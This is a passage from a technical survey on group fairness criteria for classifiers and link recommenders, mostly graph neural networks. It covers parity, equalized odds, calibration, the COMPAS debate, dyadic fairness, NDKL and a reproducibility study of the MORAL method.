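Separation can also make the complete embedding reveal more about group membership. FairSplit stores group information in a part of the embedding that the classifier ignores. In its experiment on celebrity photographs, a linear probe predicted gender from the complete embedding with a balanced accuracy of 94.8%, up from 85.7% without fairness training. A company using such a method should delete the sensitive part before storing the embeddings or sharing them with other products.

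## Prediction-level fairness when the model classifies people

Prediction-level criteria directly compare a model's decisions, which are what applicants experience. The main criteria compare either all members of each group, only the qualified members, or the qualified and unqualified members separately.

### Parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds

Let $\hat{y} = 1$ mean that the model selects a person, for example by approving a loan, and let $y = 1$ mean that the person is truly qualified. The statistical parity gap, also called the demographic parity gap, is the difference between the groups' selection rates:

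$$\Delta_{\text{parity}} = \left| P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = A) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = B) \right|$$

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among qualified people only, whose selection rate is the true positive rate:

$$\Delta_{\text{opp}} = \left| P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, s = A) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, s = B) \right|$$

Equalized odds extends equal opportunity by also requiring that unqualified people be selected at the same rate, the false positive rate, in both groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed both criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equalized odds involves two differences between groups, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate, and papers combine them in different ways. Reporting the larger difference is more cautious than reporting the average, which can make a large gap in one rate look moderate.

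The abbreviation EO can stand for equal opportunity or equalized odds. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* uses it for equal opportunity, as many graph papers do, while the survey by Chen and colleagues uses the symbol ΔEO for both. Before comparing two papers, readers should check whether their formulas include unqualified people.

In the example networks, persons 1, 2, 3 and 5 are qualified, so the base rates are 3/4 and 1/4. The table compares several possible selections.

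| Selected | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Gap in false positive rates | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5 (everyone qualified) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (all of group A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 5 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A perfect classifier has a parity gap of 1/2 but satisfies the other two criteria. The simple averaging model from the first section, with a threshold of 0, selects all of group A in both networks. It makes two mistakes, as do two of the selections that satisfy parity, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

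Selecting 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 also satisfies parity, although it picks the qualified people in group A and the unqualified people in group B. Hardt and colleagues warn that this can happen unintentionally if the model has little training data for one group.

### Several groups and the direction of a gap

With more than two groups, the parity gap is the highest selection rate minus the lowest, and the equal opportunity gap is the same difference between true positive rates. Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis*, argue that analysts should report every group's rate, because readers cannot tell from a single absolute gap which group is disadvantaged. They removed the absolute value from earlier results for two graph neural networks that predicted how much shoppers on the Chinese platform Taobao spend. For CatGCN, the signed gaps between two age groups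 were −4.5 points for parity and +13.9 points for equal opportunity, so the group with the lower selection rate had the higher true positive rate. For RHGN, both signs were reversed.

Merging groups can also hide a gap. The shoppers fall into seven age classes, which the earlier study had merged into two. RHGN predicted medium or high spending for 72% of the class with the lowest rate and 92% of the class with the highest, a gap of 20 points. For the two merged groups, Purificato and colleagues report rates of 89% and 80%. One class in the favoured group had a rate of 81%, and one in the other group had a rate of 89%.

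Merging probably had a larger effect than the two merged rates suggest. These rates match unweighted averages over the classes, which give a class of 17 people as much weight as one of 50,000. If the test data has the same age mix as the full data, weighting the classes by size gives 88% and 87%, which almost eliminates the gap.

### Hard and soft gaps

A classifier usually gives each person a score between 0 and 1 and selects those above a threshold. The hard parity gap compares the share of people selected in each group, and the soft parity gap compares the groups' average scores.

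Suppose that everyone in group A scores 0.4, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.7. Both averages are 0.4, so the soft gap is 0. But a threshold of 0.5 selects nobody in group A and half of group B, a hard gap of 50 points. A threshold of 0.3 selects all of group A and half of group B, which favours group A instead. Conversely, if everyone in group A scores 0.6 and everyone in group B scores 0.9, the soft gap is 0.3, but a threshold of 0.5 selects everybody, so the hard gap is 0.

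Kariotakis and Konar found that an earlier theoretical limit on the parity gap in node classification applies only to the soft gap. The soft and hard gaps would be equal if a lender drew each decision at random with the predicted probability, but lenders normally use a threshold. Kariotakis and Konar's own limit for node classification also applies to the soft gap, although their experiments measure the hard gap.

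A stricter requirement is that the groups have the same distribution of scores, so that any threshold selects the same share of each group. *FnRGNN* (2025), which deals with models that predict a number for each node, distinguishes equal distributions of predictions from equal averages. The Wasserstein distance from the previous section measures how far the groups are from having equal distributions, because it equals the hard gap averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It is 0.3 in the example with scores of 0.4 in one group and 0.1 and 0.7 in the other.

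### The minimum error under parity

The previous section gave a minimum error for embeddings that are independent of the group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the same limit applies whenever the decisions satisfy parity. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the base rates, and suppose the classifier selects a share $r$ of each group. In group A, at least $|p_A - r|$ of the decisions must be wrong, because the classifier selects either too many people or too few. The same holds for group B, so

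$$\text{Err}_A + \text{Err}_B \;\ge\; |p_A - r| + |r - p_B| \;\ge\; |p_A - p_B|$$

At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more. If a parity gap of $g$ remains, the same steps show that the two groups' error rates add up to at least $|p_A - p_B| - g$. For the example networks, the minimum under parity is again two errors in eight.

The limit applies to any model and weights the two groups' error rates equally, whereas overall accuracy weights them by group size. Suppose group A has 900 applicants and group B has 100, again with base rates of 3/4 and 1/4. The most accurate way to satisfy parity is to approve the 675 qualified people in group A and 75 people in group B, 50 of whom are unqualified. Only 5% of all decisions are wrong, but half of the decisions in group B are. If the base rates were swapped, the most accurate solution would reject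 50 of the 75 qualified people in group B.

One alternative is accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends it as a criterion that does not rule out a perfect classifier. But it is weak on its own. In the example, selecting everyone in group A and nobody in group B satisfies it, because each group then has one wrong decision (giving person 4 a loan and denying person 5 one).

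### Combining parity with the other criteria

A classifier can satisfy parity and equalized odds together only if it is useless or the base rates are equal. To see why, let $t$ be the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, each the same in both groups. The selection rate in group $s$ is $p_s t + (1 - p_s) f$, so the difference between the groups is

$$(p_A - p_B)(t - f)$$

Parity requires this to be 0. If the base rates differ, then $t = f$, so the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random.

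Parity and equal opportunity can hold together in a useful classifier, but the group with the lower base rate must then have more false positives. If group B has the lower base rate and $f_B$ is its false positive rate, equating the two selection rates gives

$$f_B \;\ge\; \frac{(p_A - p_B)\,t}{1 - p_B}$$

In the example, with $t = 1$, the minimum is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Selecting people 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 meets this minimum exactly, because two of the three unqualified people in group B get a loan.

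Many graph papers report only accuracy and the parity and equal opportunity gaps. In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) retested several published methods on a credit data set and also measured false positive rates. The sensitive attribute was age, and 78% of the labels were positive. The last row of the table shows what a lender would achieve without any model.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | False positive rate |
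|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph convolutional network | 75.7% | 14.6 | 12.3 | 46.0% |
| FairGP | 78.0% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 84.7% |
| FairSIN | 77.9% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 99.8% |
| FairGSE | 75.1% | 5.1 | 3.4 | 41.5% |
| Approving everyone | 78% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

FairSIN had near-zero gaps and was more accurate than the ordinary network, but it approved nearly everyone. (The paper says it labelled nearly all customers as defaulters, but most customers repay, so a positive label more likely means repayment.) Its AUC was 0.72, so its scores carried information about repayment. A higher threshold would have used more of that information, though perhaps with larger gaps. Equalized odds would not have revealed the problem either, because approving everyone gives both groups a false positive rate of 100%. Papers should therefore report the error rates as well as the gaps.

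Label imbalance seems to be a large part of the cause. On Pokec-n, where about half of the labels are positive, false positive rates ranged from 18% to 32%.

Ye and colleagues reweight edges to maximise structural entropy, a measure of how evenly connections are spread across nodes and groups. Their results on the credit data are encouraging, but the theory behind them is not sound. They claim an upper limit on the false positive rate of any classifier. For a graph with maximum entropy, this limit would be at most 50%, yet a classifier that approves everyone has a false positive rate of 100% on every graph.

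### Precision and calibration

Lenders and courts often want a prediction to mean the same thing for every group. For yes-or-no predictions, this requires equal precision, the share of selected people who are truly positive. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how precision ties the error rates to the base rate. In a group with base rate $p$, true positives make up $p \cdot \text{TPR}$ of the group and false positives make up $(1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$. Precision fixes the ratio between them:

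$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives.

Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A positive prediction here harms the defendant. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. If precision and the true positive rate were both 60% in each group, the formula would give false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. This explains how the news organisation ProPublica could find that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for black defendants while its maker could show that precision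 was about equal. Both findings were correct, and no adjustment of the score could have fully satisfied both standards.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. A score is calibrated if, among people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% are truly positive, and likewise for every other value. They also ask that truly positive people have the same average score $x$ in both groups, and truly negative people the same average score $z$. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

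$$p_s = p_s x + (1 - p_s) z \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = \frac{p_s}{1-p_s}(1 - x)$$

This can hold for two different base rates only if $x = 1$ and $z = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that slightly relaxed conditions still require the data to be close to perfect prediction or to equal base rates.

Calibrated scores also have a soft parity gap equal to the difference in base rates. Calibration alone is a weak protection. In the example networks, scores of 0.75 for everyone in group A and 0.25 for everyone in group B are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 selects all of group A and nobody in group B.

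### Choosing a criterion when the labels may be wrong

Parity suits decisions where equal shares are themselves the goal. Chouldechova gives employment and university admissions as examples, because law or policy may call for equal proportions there, but finds parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The main objection is that parity rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ between groups.

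Equal opportunity has no such conflict, and it protects the people with the strongest claim to a loan, those who would repay. Hardt and colleagues also argue that it gives lenders a reason to improve poor predictions. If a model predicts poorly for one group, the lender has to approve more of that group's unqualified applicants to keep the true positive rate up, and so bears the cost of the bad predictions. This incentive works only if the lender can't equalize the rates more cheaply by rejecting a larger share of the other group's qualified applicants.

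Equalized odds is the better choice when false positives also do harm, for instance when borrowers end up with debts they can't repay, or when a positive prediction means a longer prison sentence.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds both depend on the recorded label. Suppose person 6 would repay a loan but is recorded as unqualified, perhaps because nobody has ever given them one. A model that perfectly reproduces the records approves 1, 2, 3 and 5, and its measured equal opportunity gap is 0. Its true gap is 1/2, because it approves all three qualified people in group A but only one of the two in group B. Chouldechova raises the same concern about the COMPAS data, which include only the offences that came to light. American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, and if the chance of being caught differs by group, the measured error rates are misleading.

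The parity gap does not use labels, so label errors can't distort it. This makes parity more attractive when the records reflect past discrimination. But parity can't replace better labels, because it doesn't identify which members of a group deserve approval.

Even when the labels are correct, the criteria in this section can't show why a score predicts the outcome. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which the score, the group and the outcome have the same joint distribution, so every criterion gives the same result for both. In one, the best score relies on a stand-in for the group, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it relies on wealth, which differs between groups but directly determines repayment. The same ambiguity arises when a graph model uses friends' repayment records, which might predict a borrower's repayment because friends help each other out or only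 because they reveal the borrower's group.

### Penalties added to the loss

Most methods for graph neural networks enforce fairness during training. The simplest way is to add the gap to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \left| \frac{1}{|V_A|} \sum_{v \in V_A} f(v) - \frac{1}{|V_B|} \sum_{v \in V_B} f(v) \right|$$

Here $f(v)$ is the score of node $v$, $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the training nodes in each group, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the fairness penalty. For equal opportunity, the sums run only over nodes with a positive label. Equalized odds needs a second penalty for nodes with a negative label. The covariance penalty that Dai and Wang added to FairGNN is closely related, because for two groups the covariance between group and score is the difference in average scores multiplied by the two groups' population shares. The same gap is therefore penalized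 less when one group is small.

The formula uses the soft gap because a small change in the weights usually leaves every decision the same, which makes the gradient of the hard gap zero and useless for training. But a model can bring the soft penalty to zero without making fair decisions. In the example where group A scores 0.4 and group B scores 0.1 or 0.7, the penalty is 0 because both groups average 0.4.

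One remedy is to pass each score through a steep curve around the threshold before averaging. With the logistic function $\sigma((f - 0.5)/0.05)$, the averages become 0.12 and 0.49, and the penalty is 0.37. A steeper curve brings the penalty closer to the true gap of 0.5 but gives almost no gradient for people whose scores are far from the threshold. Another remedy is to compare whole distributions of scores. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) includes a baseline that does this by applying the maximum mean discrepancy, described in the previous section, to the network's outputs.

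The weight $\lambda$ has no natural value, and Kariotakis and Konar criticise penalty methods for the extensive tuning this requires. A very large weight favours giving everyone the same score, which satisfies every criterion but has no predictive value. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead minimise the task loss under the constraint that unfairness stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$. A tolerance of two percentage points, for example, is easier to justify to a regulator than a weight. Zhu, Xie and colleagues also note that most methods need group labels for training, which privacy law may make unavailable.

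A model trained with a fairness penalty doesn't need anyone's group membership after training, but some graph methods do. For example, Kariotakis and Konar's FairProp equalises the group averages inside its message-passing layers, so it needs group membership whenever it computes new embeddings.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues change the decision thresholds without retraining the model. For parity, the lender picks a threshold for each group so that the same share of each group qualifies. For equal opportunity, the lender picks thresholds that give each group the same true positive rate. One fixed threshold per group is enough if scores vary continuously. When many people have the same score, as in the group where everyone scores 0.4, a threshold selects all or none of them, so selecting half of them requires a lottery.

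Equalized odds usually requires a lottery even without ties, because two rates must match and each group has only one threshold. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 90% in group A and 60% in group B, with a false positive rate of 30% in both. One solution is to leave group B's decisions unchanged, keep a random 65% of the approvals in group A and approve a random 15% of its rejected applicants. The rates in group A then become

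$$0.9 \times 0.65 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 \times 0.65 + 0.7 \times 0.15 = 0.3$$

Both groups now have the same rates, but only because qualified people in group A are worse off; nobody in group B has gained. Hardt and colleagues accept this consequence of equalized odds, which limits a model's performance for every group to its performance for the group it predicts worst. In their study of about 300,000 American credit scores, a hypothetical lender kept 93% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80% under equalized odds and 70% under parity.

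Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of being qualified, given their features and group, no method can satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds with a lower expected loss than adjusting the score's thresholds afterwards. Real scores are less accurate, and adjusting thresholds can't correct a bad ranking. In network 2, one round of averaging gives persons 7 and 8 a higher value (−0.2) than persons 5 and 6 (−1). Thresholds that select two people from each group therefore accept persons 1, 2, 7 and 8. This satisfies parity, but it rejects the only qualified person in group B and gets half of all decisions wrong.

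| Method | Data needed to set it up | Data needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for parity | Groups | Usually only the model's normal inputs |
| Penalty for equal opportunity or equalized odds | Groups and true labels | Usually only the model's normal inputs |
| Thresholds for parity | Scores and groups | Score and group |
| Thresholds for equal opportunity | Scores, groups and true labels | Score and group |
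| Thresholds for equalized odds | Scores, groups and true labels | Score, group and usually a random draw |

The main advantage of thresholds is that they work with any model, including one that a company has bought and cannot retrain. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang, 2021) uses thresholds to optimise several criteria at once from a model's outputs, and its method can be applied on top of other fairness methods. The main drawback is that the lender must know each applicant's group and openly treat the groups differently, which may itself be illegal under a law such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

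A network offers a partial way around this. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (2023) describes a method that spreads positive decisions throughout the network while changing as few decisions as possible, without using group labels. In a test on political blogs, the researchers first gave positive labels only to selected groups. The method reduced the measured inequality between the groups from 0.85 to 0.04 but had to change 32% of the labels. The method relies on homophily by group, which is very strong among these blogs. It would probably do little to balance decisions between groups that mix almost at random, such as genders in the Facebook network.

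## Prediction-level fairness when the model recommends links

A site that recommends contacts makes decisions about pairs of people, who often belong to different groups. Person 1 is in group A and person 5 is in group B, so a link between them belongs to neither group alone, and fairness criteria for classifying people don't apply to it directly. Most methods therefore sort pairs by whether both people are in the same group, and compare same-group pairs with mixed pairs.

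### Parity and equal opportunity for pairs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, gave this approach its usual form. If $g(u,v)$ is the model's score for a link between $u$ and $v$, and $s_u$ is the group of $u$, the dyadic parity gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{dyadic}} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[g(u,v) \mid s_u = s_v] - \mathbb{E}[g(u,v) \mid s_u \neq s_v]\,\big|$$

For yes-or-no predictions, each average is the share of pairs of that kind that the model predicts are linked. A model that reproduced the edges of network 1 exactly would predict links for 8 of the 12 within-group pairs and 4 of the 16 cross-group pairs, a gap of 2/3 − 1/4, or about 42 percentage points. A perfect predictor therefore violates dyadic parity whenever the groups are segregated, just as a perfect classifier violates ordinary parity when base rates differ.

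The equal opportunity version compares only pairs that have a true link, so a perfect predictor has a gap of 0. *On Dyadic Fairness* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a critique of the original paper, points out that a model can satisfy parity for links, as for loans, by choosing accurately in one category and at random in the other. In network 1, such a model might select six within-group pairs, all of them real links, and eight random cross-group pairs. It selects 50% of the pairs in each category, but finds 75% of the real within-group links and, on average, only 50% of the real cross-group links.

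As with predictions about people, equal opportunity for links depends on the recorded labels. Two people who never connected because no site introduced them count as a pair that should not have a link.

### FairAdj

Li and colleagues' method, FairAdj, keeps every edge of the network but learns how much weight each one gets in message passing. It alternates between training the graph neural network to predict links and adjusting the edge weights to reduce the dyadic parity gap. It cannot add edges, and the weights each person gives to themselves and their neighbours must be non-negative and add up to 1.

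In network 1, everyone starts with a weight of 1/4 on themselves and on each of their three neighbours. If the weight on the cross-group neighbour rises to 1/2 and the other three weights fall to 1/6, every average becomes 0 and all pairs get the same score. Because the only feature here is the group, the model then can't distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones. In network 2, persons 1, 2, 5 and 6 have no cross-group neighbours, so no choice of weights changes their averages in the first round. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a method that keeps the original edges can't guarantee an arbitrarily small gap, and they derive bounds on the gap.

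On a Facebook network of 4,018 people at an American university, with gender as the sensitive attribute, FairAdj reduced the parity gap from 2.2 points to 1.5 compared with an ordinary graph neural network, while the AUC fell from 0.876 to 0.870. Equal opportunity improved more, with the largest difference in the share of real links missed, over all possible thresholds, falling from 7.6 points to 2.8. FairAdj also recommended more cross-group links but recovered fewer real links.

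In *FairLP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) identified the unequal density of within-group and cross-group links in the training graph as a cause of bias, and rebalanced the two before training.

### Three objections to dyadic parity

Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) argue in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* that dyadic parity is the wrong measure for link recommendation. Suppose a site recommends eight new links in network 1. Sixteen pairs have no edge yet: two within group A (1-3 and 2-4), two within group B (5-7 and 6-8) and 12 between the groups. A list satisfies parity among these candidates if it contains two of the four within-group pairs and six of the 12 cross-group pairs.

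They first object that merging A-A pairs with B-B pairs can hide favouritism. The two within-group recommendations could both be in group A. The site would then recommend every possible new link within group A and none within group B, but the parity gap would still be 0.

This objection is sound, but an analyst can still use rates by calculating one each for A-A, A-B and B-B pairs and reporting the highest minus the lowest. For the list that favours group A, the three rates are 100%, 50% and 0%, a gap of 100 percentage points. With one recommendation from each group, all three rates are 50%. Spinelli and colleagues had already used a measure for separate subgroups of pairs in 2021.

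Mattos and colleagues also object that parity doesn't depend on the order of the recommendations. Users pay most attention to the first few, but the gap is the same whether the six cross-group links come first or last.

Part of this problem depends on how a study calculates the gap. If it compares the average scores of the within-group and cross-group links on the list, almost any list will look fair, because links near the top have similar scores. A list with 99 within-group links and one cross-group link could have a gap near 0. Comparing the rates at which within-group and cross-group candidates make the list would detect this imbalance, but would not account for the order of the list.

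The remaining objection is that standard message passing gives identical embeddings to nodes in symmetric positions with identical features, even if the nodes belong to different groups. Without the group feature, everyone in network 1 gets the same embedding because each person has three neighbours, so all 28 pairs get the same score. Training then can't raise the score of 1-7 relative to 1-3, even though only one of these pairs is cross-group. Mattos and colleagues conclude that fair embeddings don't ensure fair link predictions.

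With the original features of +1 and −1, the groups are no longer symmetric, so the model can score the two kinds of pairs differently. Exact symmetry is probably uncommon in real data with many features. Mattos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy graph but do not measure how often it occurs, so this is the weakest of their objections in practice.

### A measure that takes rank into account

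Their preferred measure is normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL), which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, introduced for searches of job candidates at LinkedIn. It compares the mix of types at the top of a list with a target mix, for every possible cut-off:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)} \sum_{j} \hat\pi_{k,j} \ln\frac{\hat\pi_{k,j}}{\pi_j}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

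Here $\pi_j$ is the target share of pair type $j$, $\hat\pi_{k,j}$ is its share among the first $k$ recommendations, and $K$ is the length of the list. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the target and recommended shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The factor $1/\log_2(k+1)$ gives more weight to the top of the list.

Mattos and colleagues use the mix of links in the existing network as the target. Network 1 has four edges of each type, so the target share for each type is 1/3. The table shows this target applied to four lists of eight recommendations.

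| Order of recommendations | Dyadic parity gap | NDKL |
|---|---|---|
| A-A, A-A, then six A-B | 0 | 0.72 |
| A-A, B-B, then six A-B | 0 | 0.44 |
| Six A-B, then A-A, B-B | 0 | 1.01 |
| A-A, A-B, B-B, A-A, A-B, B-B, A-B, A-B | 0.67 | 0.36 |

NDKL differs among the three lists that satisfy parity. It is higher for the first list than for the second because the first omits links within group B, and it is highest for the third because within-group links appear only at the end. The fourth list has the lowest NDKL but violates parity because it includes all four within-group candidates and only a third of the cross-group ones.

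NDKL values are hard to interpret on their own. Mattos and colleagues give 0 as the minimum, but no list can reach it if the target includes more than one type, because the first recommendation, taken alone, has only one type. This matters less in longer lists, so NDKL tends to fall as $K$ rises even if the ranking method stays the same. Two values are comparable only if the list length and the target are the same.

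Geyik and colleagues point out that NDKL also doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage. Replacing the two A-A links in the first list with B-B links would leave NDKL at 0.72. They therefore pair it with skew, the logarithm of the ratio of a type's share among the first $k$ results to its target share. Skew is negative for types with too few results.

Skew is especially important for small groups. In one of Mattos and colleagues' data sets, a credit network with age as the sensitive attribute, the rarest pair type makes up 2% of links. If a long list omitted this type but kept the other two in proportion, the KL divergence would be only $-\ln 0.98$, or about 0.02. A site can therefore score very well on NDKL while recommending no links within a small minority.

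### MORAL

Mattos and colleagues also propose a method for producing rankings with a low NDKL. MORAL, which did well on the synthetic blog networks described earlier, works as follows:

1. It trains three separate link predictors, one each on the A-A, A-B and B-B links.
2. Each predictor scores the candidate pairs of its own type and sorts them from best to worst.
3. For the first position in the final list, the method calculates the KL divergence that would result from adding each predictor's best pair, and adds the pair that gives the lowest value.
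4. It repeats this for every further position, using the best pairs that remain.

In network 1, breaking ties in favour of A-A, then A-B, gives the fourth list in the table. The scores determine which A-A pair comes first, but the order of types depends only on the target, as long as no type runs out of candidates. The design therefore guarantees a low NDKL, but it leaves open how many of the recommended links are good.

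The experiments measured precision, the share of the top 1,000 pairs that were real links withheld from training. MORAL had the lowest NDKL on all six data sets, between 0.01 and 0.04. Its precision was 0.80 on a network of basketball players and at least 0.95 on the other five. FairLP was more precise on the basketball network (0.86), but its NDKL was 0.20, compared with 0.02 for MORAL. Some competing methods had suspiciously poor results, including DetConstSort, one of Geyik and colleagues' re-ranking methods, which had a precision of 0.00 on two data sets.

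### The reproducibility study

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the main experiments. They confirmed that MORAL combines a very low NDKL with high precision, but their results for the competing methods differed greatly from the original ones. The table compares the two sets of results on the Facebook data.

| Method | NDKL, original | NDKL, repeated | Precision, original | Precision, repeated |
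|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairAdj | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| FairWalk | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| DetConstSort | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| MORAL | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

DetConstSort matched MORAL's precision to two decimal places on all six data sets, and its NDKL was at most 0.02 higher. Oldenburg and colleagues ran it on the output of MORAL's three predictors, so the two methods differed only in the final merging step. This suggests that MORAL's merging rule is only slightly better than DetConstSort, which dates from 2019. On the German credit data, FairAdj was more precise than MORAL (0.99 against 0.95) with the same NDKL of 0.01. The study covered only three of the nine competing methods, so the original figures for the other six remain unchecked.

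The released code differed from the paper. It calculated the target from the groups of individual people instead of the types of links, and parity from the group of only one person in each pair. The merging step used raw counts, where the paper specifies shares. The release also omitted code for NDKL and for splitting the data, although Mattos and colleagues later supplied an NDKL implementation.

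Studies also differ in whether they use gender or region as the sensitive attribute for the Slovak network Pokec. This choice has a large effect on the target. The original paper lists 5% of Pokec-n links as cross-group, whereas Oldenburg and colleagues, using gender, found 54%. For the related Pokec-z data, one of their tables gives 5% and another gives the equivalent of 55%.

Oldenburg and colleagues report that the parity gap stayed nearly flat as the balance between the two kinds of within-group links changed, while NDKL varied. This supports the original objections, but they calculated the gap from the average scores of the top 1,000 links, the version that makes almost any list look fair, so the result is weaker evidence against comparing rates among all candidates.

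The test data also made a low NDKL easy to achieve. Oldenburg and colleagues chose the non-links in each test set so that their mix of types matched that of the real links. Even before the merging step, MORAL's predictors together had an average NDKL of only 0.020, which merging reduced to 0.007. A real site would choose from all unlinked pairs, whose mix can be very different. In network 1, for instance, three quarters of the unlinked pairs are cross-group.

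The study added several new tests:

- A second fairness measure compares the target with a single position-weighted mix for the whole list. MORAL again did best, with a clearer lead than under NDKL. Both measures use the same target, however, so this does not test whether the target is fair.
- On synthetic networks, deviations from the target were largest when about 60% of edges ran within groups. Precision tended to fall as homophily rose, probably because the cross-group predictor had fewer links to learn from.
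- With ten age classes instead of two, there are 55 types of pairs and MORAL needs 55 predictors. Precision stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, but NDKL rose steadily with the number of types.

### Preserving the mix or equalising rates

Dyadic parity and NDKL with Mattos and colleagues' target have opposite ideals. The NDKL target preserves the existing mix of links, so one third of predicted links in network 1 should be cross-group. Dyadic parity requires links to be predicted at equal rates for cross-group and within-group pairs. Over all 28 pairs, the cross-group share of predicted links must then be 16/28, or 57%. If the site recommends only new contacts, it must be 12 of every 16 recommendations, or 75%.

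The size of this conflict depends on the network. The shares below follow from the link counts and densities that Li and colleagues report for three of their data sets.

| Network | Groups | Cross-group share of existing links | Cross-group share under equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2 | 33% | 57% |
| University Facebook network, by gender | 2 | 45% | 49% |
| Second university Facebook network, by gender | 2 | 37% | 50% |
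| Cora citation network, by topic | 7 | 19% | 82% |

The choice hardly matters in the first university network, but in Cora, equal rates would require most predicted citations to link different topics, which makes little sense for papers.

The choice also affects how a network develops. Suppose people accept every recommendation. If a site adds six links to network 1, two of each type, the homophily ratio stays at 2/3. If it instead adds the second list in the earlier table, which satisfies parity, network 1 then has ten links within groups and ten between them, and its assortativity falls from 1/3 to 0.

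The main argument for equal rates is that recommendations can entrench segregation. Li and colleagues warn that a site that keeps suggesting people of the same religion or ethnic group will separate those groups further over time. Contacts can also bring material advantages. Mattos and colleagues cite research on professional networks in which men's closed circles pass on more job leads, and a model-based estimate that white women receive 33% fewer leads on average. Their target of preserving the existing mix fits poorly with this example because it would do little to change the disparity.

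The argument for preserving the mix is that a site should not override people's choices about whom to know. *On Dyadic Fairness*, the 2022 critique, notes that members of marginalised groups often look for others who share their identity, particularly if they feel isolated offline. Many also rely on safe spaces online, where recommendations of hostile users could cause serious harm. Equal rates would make both needs harder to meet. Preserving the mix also tends to reduce accuracy less, because the real links used for testing have roughly that mix.

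But an existing mix reflects who had the opportunity to meet as well as choice. Oldenburg and colleagues describe the target as a way to avoid amplifying bias, not to correct it. With this target, a low NDKL means only that the recommendations resemble the existing network.

Equal rates are easier to justify than preserving the mix where contacts give access to jobs or information, but the reverse is true for friendship and mutual support. Neither target ensures that cross-group links reach the people who lack them, a concern that motivates the k-hop fairness of Marey and colleagues.

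An analyst who favours equal rates can still use NDKL, because the formula works with any target. Geyik and colleagues suggest basing the target on a reference population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment. For new links in network 1, equal rates correspond to a target of 1/8 A-A, 3/4 A-B and 1/8 B-B. With this target, the list that starts with six cross-group links has the lowest NDKL of the four, down from 1.01 to 0.25, and the NDKL of MORAL's list rises from 0.36 to 0.81. MORAL would produce a different list with this target, since its merging step follows the mix the analyst chooses.

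## When fairness at one level carries over to the next

Editing a graph's edges makes decisions fairer only if the change carries over from neighbourhoods to embeddings and then from embeddings to predictions. Short calculations show what each step preserves and where fairness can be lost or regained.

### From neighbourhoods to embeddings

Suppose a feature averages $\mu_A$ in group A and $\mu_B$ in group B, and the groups' average own-group shares are $p_A$ and $p_B$. If people's neighbours are typical members of their groups, averaging over neighbours gives members of A an expected value of $p_A\mu_A + (1-p_A)\mu_B$ and members of B an expected value of $p_B\mu_B + (1-p_B)\mu_A$. The new gap between the group means is the difference:

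$$(p_A + p_B - 1)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

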